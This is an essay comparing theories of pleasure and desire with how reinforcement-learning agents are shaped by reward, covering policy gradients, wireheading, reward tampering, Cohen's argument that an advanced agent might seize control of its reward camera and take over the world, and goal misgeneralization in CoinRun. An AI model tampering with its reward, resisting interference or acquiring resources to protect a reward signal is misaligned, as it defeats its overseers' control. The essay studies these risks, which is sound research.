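A similar complaint seems to apply to reinforcement hedonism, because months of broken sleep might wear away a parent's concern for a baby if that concern depended on pleasure. Garson answers that the alternative would be a different mechanism for maintaining desires, and nobody knows how much energy that mechanism would need. That is a fair reply to Sober and Wilson's original argument, but it doesn't explain why parental concern so often survives the broken sleep.

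Desires that people never satisfy are another difficulty for the view that a desire persists only through pleasure. Garson's example is a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it. On this view, his desire should have faded long ago. Garson answers that a desire can also bring pleasure when a person merely imagines satisfying it, and that the monk's enjoyment of the thought sets up "a kind of 'virtual reinforcement scheme'". Similarly, a man may know that taking revenge would be no fun and still want it because he enjoys picturing it. This case is awkward for inferential hedonism, which implies that he wants revenge only if he believes it will bring him pleasure.

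But perhaps the monk enjoys thinking about sex *because* he wants it. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* proposes that wanting something just is being disposed to enjoy imagining it. If so, every desire involves this disposition by definition, and finding the pleasure is no evidence that it sustains the desire. A better test is whether desires persist once their satisfaction becomes painful to imagine, and some seem to. A mother whose child disappeared ten years ago may desperately want to know what happened, although she expects the worst and can't bear to imagine being told. Since Garson counts avoiding pain as a kind of pleasure, he could answer that knowing would at least relieve her uncertainty. Perhaps it would, but if the theory can explain her desire this way, it is hard to think of a lasting desire it couldn't explain.

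### Sugar water and nausea

For scientific support, Garson turns to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose theory of pleasure began with an experience he had on holiday in Palermo. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe it in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain* (edited by Kringelbach and Berridge, 2010). Dickinson was thirsty, ate watermelon for the first time, and found it delicious. That evening he was sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and walked back to the market for more watermelon, but when he tasted it, it disgusted him. Animals readily associate sickness with a new flavour, even when hours separate the two, so he had probably acquired an aversion to watermelon on the first evening, yet he still wanted it until he tasted it again.

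Balleine and Dickinson recreated the episode with rats in 1991. In a single session they taught thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, then immediately injected them with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. When the rats later had access to the lever again, it delivered nothing, so only their memory of the sugar water could motivate them. They pressed as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group had the same training and illness but tasted the sugar water in a different cage before returning to the lever. These rats showed little interest in pressing it.

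Two drug experiments suggest that how much the rats pressed the lever depended on what they had felt while tasting the reward. In one, some rats received ondansetron, which reduces nausea, before tasting the sugar water again. They later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it without the drug. When the researchers gave ondansetron only during the lever test, it had no effect. In the other experiment, well-fed rats ate a tasty food after receiving midazolam, a sedative that appears to make food more enjoyable. They later pressed more for that food than rats that had eaten it without the drug.

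Dickinson and Balleine explain these results by supposing that two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, which respond directly to hunger, thirst and illness. The other system plans, using beliefs about what an action will lead to and the values the animal attaches to the outcomes. On their "hedonic interface" theory, feelings connect the two systems. When a rat tastes sugar water and feels sick, the feeling lowers the value its planning system attaches to sugar water. Until then, the planning system uses the old value, as Dickinson did on his way back to the market.

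This fits Garson's view well in one respect, because pleasure and nausea can change how much the rat wants sugar water even if it wants neither to feel pleasure nor to avoid nausea. But the experiments don't rule out inferential hedonism. A rat that wanted only pleasant tastes, and expected one from sugar water, would have behaved the same way, because the second taste changed both how the rat felt and what it had reason to expect. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could give a plausible reading of Dickinson's work, and relies on Sober and Wilson's argument to decide between the two views.

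Garson cites the theory for his claim that *only* pleasure maintains ultimate desires, but it doesn't entirely support that claim either. Dickinson has avoided watermelon ever since that second taste, and doesn't know whether it would still disgust him. If he and Balleine are right, a value lasts until a new experience revises it, even without continuing pleasure or disgust. A desire could therefore survive for decades without any pleasure if the person never came across its object. Dickinson and Balleine also allow that values can come from sources other than pleasure.

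Nausea is also more than the absence of pleasure, so the rats' illness is not quite the right test. Another of the pair's experiments comes closer. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one flavour of starch solution and to pull a chain for another. After the researchers let them fill up on one flavour, the rats worked less for it. Nothing had made them ill, and presumably the solution had just become less enjoyable. But a rat that has had enough of something for today has not lost a lasting desire for it. And when Christopher Adams trained rats for much longer, they kept working for an outcome that he had made less valuable to them. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to habit, which can sustain behaviour after either the pleasure or the desire has gone.

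### Wanting and liking

The brain seems to produce wanting and enjoyment by different mechanisms, although the two feel closely connected. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, trace "wanting" to large and robust brain systems that include a dopamine pathway. They trace "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal, rather than a considered wish.

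Researchers can measure liking in rats by their mouth and face movements, which differ for sweet and bitter tastes. Drugs that block dopamine make a signal that food is coming less motivating, but they don't change the rats' reactions to a pleasant taste. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* therefore calls the popular idea that dopamine produces sensory pleasure a myth.

Addiction is the most important human example. Pleasure may well have produced the addict's desire for a drug, but it no longer seems to sustain it. Berridge and Robinson think that addictive drugs can make the wanting system abnormally sensitive, so that an addict keeps craving a drug long after the pleasure of taking it has diminished. Some patients with Parkinson's disease similarly seem compelled to take more and more of the medicine L-DOPA without much enjoying it.

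Garson responds that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something but expects no pleasure at all from it. This helps defend inferential hedonism, which is about expectations, more than reinforcement hedonism, on which pleasure must sustain the desire. A craving that grows while the pleasure shrinks is a problem for reinforcement hedonism even if a little pleasure remains.

Dickinson and Balleine offer a better defence. They think Berridge's "wanting" drives cue-triggered habits, whereas liking sets the goals an animal plans for. If so, an addict's craving might not be an ultimate desire in Garson's sense. But addicts also plan. Someone who finds a new dealer in a strange city, or invents a story to get a prescription, is finding new ways to get the same thing, as people do when they have a desire and not just a habit.

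Wanting can also come before liking, at least in rats. The forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts two experiments that seem to conflict. In one, rats short of salt acted as though they knew salt water would now be satisfying, although they had never found it so before. In the other, thirsty rats could work for sugar water or food pellets, and strongly favoured sugar water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine's distinction may resolve the conflict, if a bodily need can make a cue more attractive directly but can change a planned goal only through experience. Even so, the salt-deprived rats were drawn to something that had never given them pleasure, which is evidence against any origin claim that covers every kind of wanting.

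### If pleasure and reinforcement have a common cause

In a footnote, Garson describes a discovery that would undermine reinforcement hedonism. Some researchers believe that dopamine signals indirectly cause both pleasure and the learning that strengthens desires, and that the pleasure contributes nothing to the learning. If they are right, a desire could always rise and fall with pleasure without depending on it. Removing the pleasure but not its cause would leave the desire as strong as before, just as lowering a measles patient's fever does not clear the rash.

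Everyday evidence can't settle this. People often stop wanting what they have stopped enjoying, but we would expect this whether the pleasure sustained the desire or both had the same cause. A decisive experiment would have to change the pleasure and nothing that comes before it. The ondansetron experiment comes fairly close, but the drug also suppresses the bodily reaction that, on Dickinson and Balleine's account, causes the feeling of nausea. That reaction might have changed the rats' goals by itself.

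Dickinson and Balleine accept that an unconscious mechanism could have done the same job, much as a factory sensor passes pressure readings to a computer, but they think evolution happened to use conscious feeling instead. Their evidence is compatible with this but hardly establishes it, and Garson also considers the evidence about dopamine's role inconclusive. This matters for the comparison with machines because the human counterpart of a reward signal is whatever does the reinforcing. If that is not pleasure, people may be more like trained agents than the word "hedonism" suggests.

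### Reward as what we want, or as how we come to want

Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder agree that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system underlies action and the other usual signs of desire, but they draw opposite conclusions about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes both positions. In 1990 Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by this system. Because these reward events combine with beliefs to cause action, she took them to play the role of desire. She also held that they are what we ultimately want, which is a version of the content claim. On her view, the woman who wants her brother to recover ultimately wants an event in her own brain, whether or not she would describe it that way.

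Schroeder (2004) argues that the system's output is a form of unconscious learning and that pleasure is only one of its effects. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If the woman's brain treats signs of her brother's recovery as rewards and learns from them, she wants him to recover. Reward learning makes this state a desire, but she desires the recovery, not the reward.

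Morillo's evidence is that the reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure. Both facts are just as likely if the system is merely one of the causes of pleasure. Other findings favour Schroeder. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes. Berridge's separation of liking from dopamine also counts against Morillo's view. She could say that we ultimately want dopamine release even when it brings no pleasure, but it is hard to see why anyone should believe that.

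Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel anything could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. The theory also reverses Garson's explanation, which is that the woman goes on wanting her brother's recovery because it is associated with pleasure. Schroeder holds that signs of his recovery count as rewards because she wants him to recover, and that pleasure follows. This is close to Butler's view that enjoyment presupposes a desire.

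Schroeder's definition gives a strange result for the mouse in the maze. The scoring code represents reaching the cheese and uses that representation to drive learning, but the code is not part of the mouse. If we count the code and the mouse as one creature, that creature wants cheese before the mouse has learned anything. If we count only the mouse, it is unclear whether it wants anything, even after it has learned to find the cheese every time. This question does not come up for people, because a person's reward system is part of the person.

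### Whether "pleasure" just means whatever reinforces

One objection to reinforcement hedonism is that its defenders could make it trivially true by calling anything that strengthens a desire "pleasure". Garson admits that this objection has some merit, because he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects further research to provide one. He replies that the thesis could still be false, because we can describe a desire that something other than pleasure reinforces. Berridge's account of addiction gives a detailed example. Experiments would have to settle whether any ultimate desires persist in this way.

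This reply works as long as we can detect pleasure without relying on what the person or animal goes on to want. Facial reactions make this possible in rats, and people can report what they feel. But the blog post *Pleasure and Desire* also counts as unconscious pleasure the signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar or fat. There may be good reasons to use the word this way, but if an unfelt signal from the gut can be a pleasure, a reinforcement hedonist could say the same of almost any signal that strengthens a desire, including the dopamine signals that were supposed to provide the counterexample. Reinforcement hedonism is a substantial claim only if "pleasure" has a narrower meaning, and addiction then counts against it.

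Garson thinks the strongest objection to his view is a simpler one. Pleasure and pain may help maintain our desires, but other things might too. Someone who helps homeless people may keep wanting to partly because she enjoys it, and would perhaps stop if it repeatedly made her miserable. Some other process might still sustain her desire when helping brings her neither pleasure nor pain. Garson says he has no argument that rules out such a process, and he recommends his view mainly as an improvement for people who already have hedonist intuitions. Someone without those intuitions can accept that pleasure maintains many desires, as the rat experiments suggest, and see no reason to think it maintains all of them.

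## How reward changes an agent, and whether it makes the agent want reward

Nobody knows for certain whether pleasure strengthens human desires or only accompanies whatever does strengthen them. With trained agents, engineers can look up how the training program uses reward, because they wrote it. Training methods use reward differently, and some are much more likely than others to produce an agent that wants reward.

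### The policy gradient

The program that trains the mouse can work out how to adjust the network with a policy gradient, which in its usual form is

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a|s) · A]

*J* is the mouse's average score under its present policy, and ∇*J* is the direction of change in the network's adjustable numbers that raises *J* fastest. π(a|s) is the probability that the mouse takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, so a small step along it makes the action more likely. *A* is the advantage, or how much better the outcome was than expected, and it is negative when the outcome was worse. Σ adds up the steps of one attempt, and E averages over many attempts.

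Suppose the mouse is at a junction where left leads to the cheese and a score of 1, and right leads to a dead end and a score of 0. At first it turns each way half the time, so its expected score is 0.5. A left turn has an advantage of 0.5, so the program makes left turns more likely, while a right turn has an advantage of −0.5, so the program makes right turns less likely. The mouse therefore becomes more likely to go left even after a failed attempt. If a single adjustable number sets the probability of turning left through a logistic curve, and the program takes steps of size 1, a first turn in either direction raises that probability from 50% to about 56%.

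As the mouse improves, its expected score approaches 1, and the advantage of reaching the cheese shrinks towards 0. If the reward always arrives, it eventually stops changing the mouse. Adding 10 to every score would not change the advantage, because the expected score would also rise by 10. The size of a reward therefore matters here only in comparison with other rewards. Pleasure is different, since a hot bath can still be pleasant after a thousand baths, and feeling good is not the same as feeling less bad than usual.

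*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains where the formula comes from. The probability of a whole attempt is the probability of the starting position, times the probability of each action the mouse took, times the probability of each result in the maze. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on the network's numbers. The other terms drop out when the program calculates how changing those numbers would change the probability of the attempt, and the score multiplies what is left. The program therefore needs no information about how the maze works or why an attempt scored well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason engineers can use policy gradients with physical robots and with scores that reflect human preferences.

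The mouse doesn't need any information about its score either. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function from states to probabilities of actions, and the state need not include reward. Engineers can add the score to what the agent observes, but the formula works just as well without it. With a language model, the score often comes from a separate network, the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train the reward model on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. The language model then writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program receives the score.

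The advantage is also a single number. It determines how far the program moves along ∇log π, and whether forwards or backwards, but the direction of ∇log π depends on the current network and on what the mouse was observing. If the mouse ends up pursuing cheese rather than yellow objects or high scores, the reward alone can't explain why. Two goals that lead to the same moves in training also earn the same rewards, which is how an agent rewarded for reaching a coin could learn to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was.

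### Learning what each place is worth

In value learning, an agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow from each state, and heads for states with high estimates. Correct estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, which Lehmann sets out. A state's value equals the reward for the next step plus the next state's value, discounted so that distant rewards count for less than near ones.

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of three squares with cheese at the far end. It gets a reward of 1 when it steps off the last square, and nothing before that. With a discount of 0.9, the last square is worth 1, the middle square 0.9, and the first square 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The mouse learns to estimate these values by trial. Each time it leaves a square, it moves its estimate for that square part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and 0.9 times its estimate for the next square.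 Value spreads backwards from the cheese to whatever leads there, much as Gay thought that people's enjoyment of what money buys spreads to money. A mouse at the entrance can decide to go in using only the number 0.81, without thinking ahead to the cheese.

What happens when the reward stops depends on whether the mouse is still learning. Suppose it corrects each estimate by half the error, which is a learning rate of 0.5. The value of the last square then falls to 0.5 on the first visit, to 0.25 on the next and to 0.125 on the one after. The other squares lose their value more slowly:

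| Walks without reward | First square | Middle square | Last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.125 |

After three unrewarded walks, the mouse still values the entrance at 0.71 and will keep going in unless somewhere else has a higher value. Dickinson was in a similar position when he walked back to the market for watermelon that would disgust him. If the engineers switch off learning before they remove the reward, the last square's value stays at 1 and the mouse keeps visiting it indefinitely.

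With a policy gradient, by contrast, the average update is zero if every attempt now scores 0, because no way of behaving scores better than any other. Small batches make the updates noisy, so the mouse's habits may drift, but nothing pushes it away from the cheese in particular. To break the habit, the engineers would have to reward something else or penalise going to the cheese. So even while training continues, whether a goal outlasts its reward depends partly on the training method.

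Engineers interpret a value learner's numbers as estimates of reward, which is a reason to say that it wants reward. But once learning has stopped, the mouse still acts on the 1 attached to an empty square exactly as before, even though that number is no longer a good estimate of anything. It would be just as reasonable to say that the mouse wants to get to that square.

### Agents that plan for reward

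Planning agents are a clearer case, because engineers can build the pursuit of reward into them. Such an agent uses a model to predict the outcome of each plan, including the total reward, and carries out the plan with the highest predicted total. The best-known theoretical example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A mouse that plans can change course as soon as it learns that the cheese has moved, while a mouse that only repeats what worked would need many more attempts.

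This planner comes close to the kind of person that psychological hedonists describe. It goes to the cheese only because it predicts reward there, so it should be willing to take the reward without the cheese. Ring and Orseau considered agents modelled on AIXI that could use a "delusion box" to alter their own inputs in any way (*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, 2011). Hibbard reports that they concluded an agent designed to maximise reward would use the box to do so (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, 2013). He compares this to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Researchers call such behaviour wireheading.

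*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a more practical version. The function that computes reward is software, and an agent that seeks to maximise the function's output may have an incentive to replace it with one that always returns the highest value. People can easily see how this would work, so in principle an advanced agent could too.

But a planner can pursue reward only as its model represents it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans ahead using the rules of Go and estimates of which positions lead to a win. Its model includes a board and stones, but no computer or stored number to tamper with. An agent built to pursue reward is at risk of wireheading only if its model also covers the process that supplies the reward.

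### Turner's argument against reward-seeking

Many people expected that any sufficiently clever agent trained on reward would come to want it, whether or not engineers had built it to plan for reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against this in an essay about agents trained by policy gradients. The question was whether such agents become reward-seekers. Turner's argument has roughly these premises:

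1. Reward affects an agent by changing it.
2. Each change builds on what was going on in the agent when it acted. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, the change strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and find the bin.
3. An agent early in training does not act on thoughts about reward, so there are no such thoughts to strengthen.
4. Training selects for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward.
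5. By the time an agent understands how its reward works, it already has other goals, and it can foresee that pursuing reward would change them.

Turner concluded that a trained agent would probably want things like clean floors, with at most a weaker interest in reward. He accepted that training could produce a reward-seeker, but thought that anyone who predicted one should explain specifically how this would happen. His conclusion is much like what a genetic hedonist believes about people, except that Turner's agent does not start out wanting reward.

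For policy gradients, the premise that reward acts by changing the agent follows from the formula. It is less certain that each change builds on what is already there, because training also creates abilities the network lacked, such as detecting cheese, which a random network can't do and a trained one often can. Turner soon amended the essay to allow for this. If training can create a cheese detector, it could presumably also create something that keeps track of reward. It probably won't in the mouse's case, because detecting cheese helps the mouse choose between left and right, whereas the score comes after the attempt is over and never appears in the maze. Turner later acknowledged that language models are different, because they have read about reward before they receive any.

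The premise about selection is correct as long as reward always matches how well the task is done. A robot that wants clean floors and one that wants reward will then score equally well, so training won't tend to favour either because of its score. But most real reward signals have errors. If the grader can't see under the sofa, a robot that thinks about what the grader will notice can skip that part and finish sooner. Critics replied that such robots will usually score a little better, so training will tend to favour them. I think this is the weakest point in Turner's argument, though how much it matters depends on how often such errors occur and whether an agent can learn to exploit them.

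To support the last premise, Turner compared the agent to a person who expects to enjoy an addictive drug but avoids it because she foresees that she might care about little else afterwards. Similarly, an agent that wants clean floors would leave a reward button alone if it saw that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons. Some critics found it odd that an agent with this much foresight wouldn't pursue the larger reward it could predict. This objection assumes that the agent already wants reward. A planner built to maximise reward would pursue it, but an agent that wants clean floors has no more reason to pursue a reward it can predict than the woman at the parking meter has to take the pill.

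An agent that doesn't want reward might still seize the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. Seizing the button therefore doesn't prove that an agent wants reward. We would learn more from whether it then pressed the button or guarded it.

Turner also used people as evidence, since they seem to learn from something like reward without devoting their lives to it. This supports the argument only to the extent that human goals come from reward. If a mother's love for her child or a baby's search for milk is partly inborn, it is a poor example of a goal that reward produced. Doubts about genetic hedonism as a theory of people therefore also weaken this argument about machines. People also do care about pleasure to some extent. Turner guessed that, unless they were really hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza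 without the pleasure.

### When training guarantees high reward

Some theorems seem to show that training must eventually make an agent pursue reward. Lehmann cites one about a procedure that repeatedly works out the value of each action under the current policy, then switches to a policy that takes the actions with the highest values. The policies converge on an optimal one, which means that no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state. If the maze contained a button that gave a reward of 100, an optimal mouse would press it and ignore the cheese.

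Such a result, however, applies only if the learner finds out what every action leads to. Turner objected that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, and that people who learned this way would have to cross the world for cocaine if it was rewarding enough. With a policy gradient, how much an agent learns about an action depends on how often it tries that action. Suppose the mouse presses the button half the time and otherwise gets cheese worth 1. In the single-number example, the average update towards the button is 0.5 × 0.5 × 99, or about 25. If the mouse presses the button only once in a million attempts, the average update is about 0.0001, and in nearly every attempt it learns nothing about the button. But a single press would have an advantage of about 99 and would change the mouse a great deal. An agent that happened to press the button early in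 training might well end up doing little besides pressing it, and Turner recommended keeping the button out of reach until the agent could understand the consequences.

Even an agent with an optimal policy may not want reward, because optimality depends on how much reward the agent gets, not why it acts. If cheese is the only source of reward, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants reward can both be optimal. The theorems give us good reason to expect agents to press any button they explored thoroughly in training, but we can't infer from them what an agent would do with a button it had never come across.

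### Agents that learn to follow reward

A policy gradient can also produce an agent that itself learns from reward. For example, engineers might train a simple network with no inputs on a machine with two levers, where only the left one pays. The network learns to pull the left lever, and if the engineers then stop training and switch the payout to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one. Suppose they instead use the same policy gradient to train a network that has a memory and observes its past payouts, and they switch the paying lever from time to time during training. This network learns to try the other lever after a few failures, and it continues to do so after training ends, when its weights no longer change.

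So even if policy gradients only reinforce behaviour, it doesn't follow that they never produce agents that pursue reward. Turner's premises fit the simple network much better than the one with a memory. Engineers gave the network with a memory its payouts as an input, and they changed the task so often that it could do well only by tracking those payouts. Many useful agents have to cope with similar changes.

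It is harder to say whether the network with a memory *wants* reward. Its whole task is to get payouts, so we can't offer it a choice between the reward and the task. It may also have learned only a rule to switch levers after three failures. But its preference for a particular lever is at most instrumental, because the preference disappears soon after that lever stops paying.

### Mistaking the signal for the goal

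Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent may come to care about its reward signal even if its designers meant the signal to stand for something else. Cohen explains the argument with an example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads.

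The agent can test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If it does, it will find that its reward matches the number on the paper. The best way to secure high reward is then to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody can interfere. Cohen thinks this would ultimately mean taking over the world, since even a small chance of interruption would give the agent a reason to acquire more resources.

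The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, understands when they are worth testing, and does not begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. It also assumes that a test has little downside, that controlling the reward is possible, and that the agent can outwit anyone who tries to stop it. Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail, and has designed an agent that would not plan in this way. He also thinks that a chess program would probably never run the test, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess games.

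Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent only learns from the piece of paper where its reward comes from. What it does next depends on what it wants. A planner built to maximise reward, whatever reward turns out to be, would keep the paper in place. An agent that had come to want a better world would have learned something about its training, but would have no reason to deceive the camera. The argument is therefore strong for agents built to pursue reward. Policy gradients don't build in that pursuit, and Turner and his critics disagree about whether they produce it anyway.

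When the interviewers raised Turner's essay, Cohen gave the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few tries working out what earns points and the rest earning them. Cohen regards this as trying to maximise reward, and doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He also thinks part of the disagreement is about wording. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while other people would say it just wants to win.

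The video games show that an agent may need to use reward as evidence about what to do, but such an agent may or may not want reward itself. A new waiter watches customers' faces to learn what good service is, and he may want to give good service or may only want smiles. De Font-Reaulx's comparison of reward with signals from the retina rests on the same distinction between using a signal as evidence and wanting it. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation could refute the hypothesis that the signal itself was the goal, but no observation forces the waiter to care only about smiles. Their argument is stronger when an agent trains on many different tasks, because reward may be the only thing common to success in all of them. Turner acknowledged that broad training might strengthen an interest in reward for this reason.

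Cohen and Turner also disagree about what evolution shows. Turner noted that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet did not produce people whose main aim is to leave as many as possible. Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and rather stupid optimiser, which hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. Engineers can use a model of the world to train an agent on situations that have not yet occurred. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to be better at getting reward than people are at leaving descendants, but a weaker reason to expect them to want reward. An agent could do well in all those situations because it wanted something else that reliably led to reward in them.

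### Origin, maintenance and content in trained agents

The three claims about pleasure and desire have different answers for different training methods.

| Method | Does the agent pursue reward from the start? | What happens if all reward stops but learning continues? | Is the agent's goal about reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | On average, nothing | Open |
| Value learning | Arguably, since it favours high estimates of reward | The goal fades as the agent revisits its object | Arguable |
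| Planning for predicted reward | Yes, by design | The agent changes its plans once it predicts no reward | Yes, as its model represents reward |

Strict genetic hedonism doesn't fit an agent that starts from a random network and learns by policy gradient, because such an agent starts with no desire for reward. Reward can still help cause the mouse's goal. If the engineers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the door, it would probably have learned to go to the door. But the goal also depends on the network's structure, its starting weights, and what the mouse happened to see and try.

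One common technique comes closer to what Gay and Mill described. Because planning is slow, engineers sometimes train a faster network to copy a planner's choices. The planner went to the cheese only for the reward, but the copy may go straight there without predicting any reward. Its pursuit of cheese would then have grown out of a pursuit of reward. That pursuit can't be instrumental in Garson's sense, because the copy doesn't believe that cheese will bring reward. It may be only a habit, however. To find out, we would have to see whether the copy looks for new routes when somebody blocks the old one.

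Reward can maintain a goal only while training continues. Once the engineers stop adjusting the network, the mouse will still go to the cheese even if they also stop computing the reward, so reinforcement hedonism would be false of this mouse. Allport's banker might gradually lose his longing for the sea if he stopped enjoying it, but the mouse no longer has any process by which its goal could fade. The network with a memory still changes levers in response to payouts after training, but its tendency to follow payouts stays the same.

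The content claim is hardest to settle for policy gradients. A mouse that has never observed its score, and has no other way to learn that the score exists, can hardly want it. An agent that can find out about its reward might come to want it, but the policy-gradient formula neither guarantees this nor rules it out.

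## Goals that only accompanied reward in training

An agent that cannot find out about its reward must be pursuing something else, if it pursues anything, but its goal may not be what its engineers meant to reward. If the cheese in a maze is always in the same corner, a mouse that heads for that corner scores as well as one that heads for the cheese, and the two would behave differently only if the cheese were moved.

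### A coin at the end of a level

Suppose an agent plays a video game in which a coin always lies at the far end of the level. In each attempt it either advances or stays put. If it advances, it reaches the end and the coin together and gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0. It advances with probability

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where σ is the logistic curve, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. The feature x₁ stands for the coin and x₂ for the end of the level, and the size of each feature represents how strongly it registers in the network. Let the coin's size be 1 and the end's size 2, perhaps because the coin covers a few pixels while the end wall fills one side of the screen. The weights w₁ and w₂ both start at 0, and training adjusts them.

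An average policy-gradient step of size 1 raises each weight by p(1 − p) times the size of its feature, where p is the current probability of advancing. At first p is 0.5, so the first step raises the weights by 0.25 and 0.5. Each feature contributes its weight times its size to the sum.

| | Coin | End of level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 1 | 2 |
| Weight after one step | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Contribution after one step | 0.25 | 1 |
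| Contribution later in training | 1 | 4 |

A feature's size affects its contribution in two ways: a larger feature's weight grows faster, and each unit of that weight contributes more. Later steps raise the weights in the same proportion, so the ratio of their contributions stays at 1 to 4.

When the contributions have reached 1 and 4, the agent advances more than 99% of the time. The engineers then put the coin on one side of the agent and the end of the level on the other. If the agent chooses according to the difference between the contributions, it goes to the end with probability σ(4 − 1), or about 95%. If the coin had been the larger feature, the same rewards would have produced an agent that goes to the coin about 95% of the time.

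### Experiments with moved goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) report the best-known experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin by the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to explain how an AI model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

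Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training. An agent that had memorised a series of moves would have got stuck or died. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores well through an unintended solution, because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

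The coin may still have attracted the agent a little. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. In the worked example, too, the coin's contribution is small but not zero. However, *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, suggests that its agent's 3.63% overperformance might come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

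In one maze experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse kept going to that corner after the experimenters moved the cheese. In another maze, the mouse learned to find a yellow line that could be anywhere. When the experimenters then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, since "yellow things" fits the rewards as well as "lines" does, and the only possible reason to favour the line is that the engineers intended it.

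The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Both learned from the same rewards, but the actor learned to head right, the critic came to favour the end wall, and neither settled on the coin. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

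### How often the goals have to come apart

A few training levels that separate the two goals can be enough to prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

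But 2% is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained mice in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the goals. With ordinary training, the mice needed about 10% of such levels to learn to prefer cheese to a corner, but only about 1% to prefer cheese to the dish it usually lay on. A small share can fail partly because it has little effect on the average reward. If 1% of levels separate the goals, a mouse that always pursues the wrong one can still average 0.99 out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may well stop there.

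The coin example also suggests that an agent with a settled preference learns slowly from the levels that could correct it. Once the contributions are 1 and 4, the agent chooses the coin in only about 5% of the levels that separate the coin from the end. If the engineers reward only the coin in those levels, learning is slow at first because p(1 − p) is about 0.045, compared with 0.25 at the start of training.

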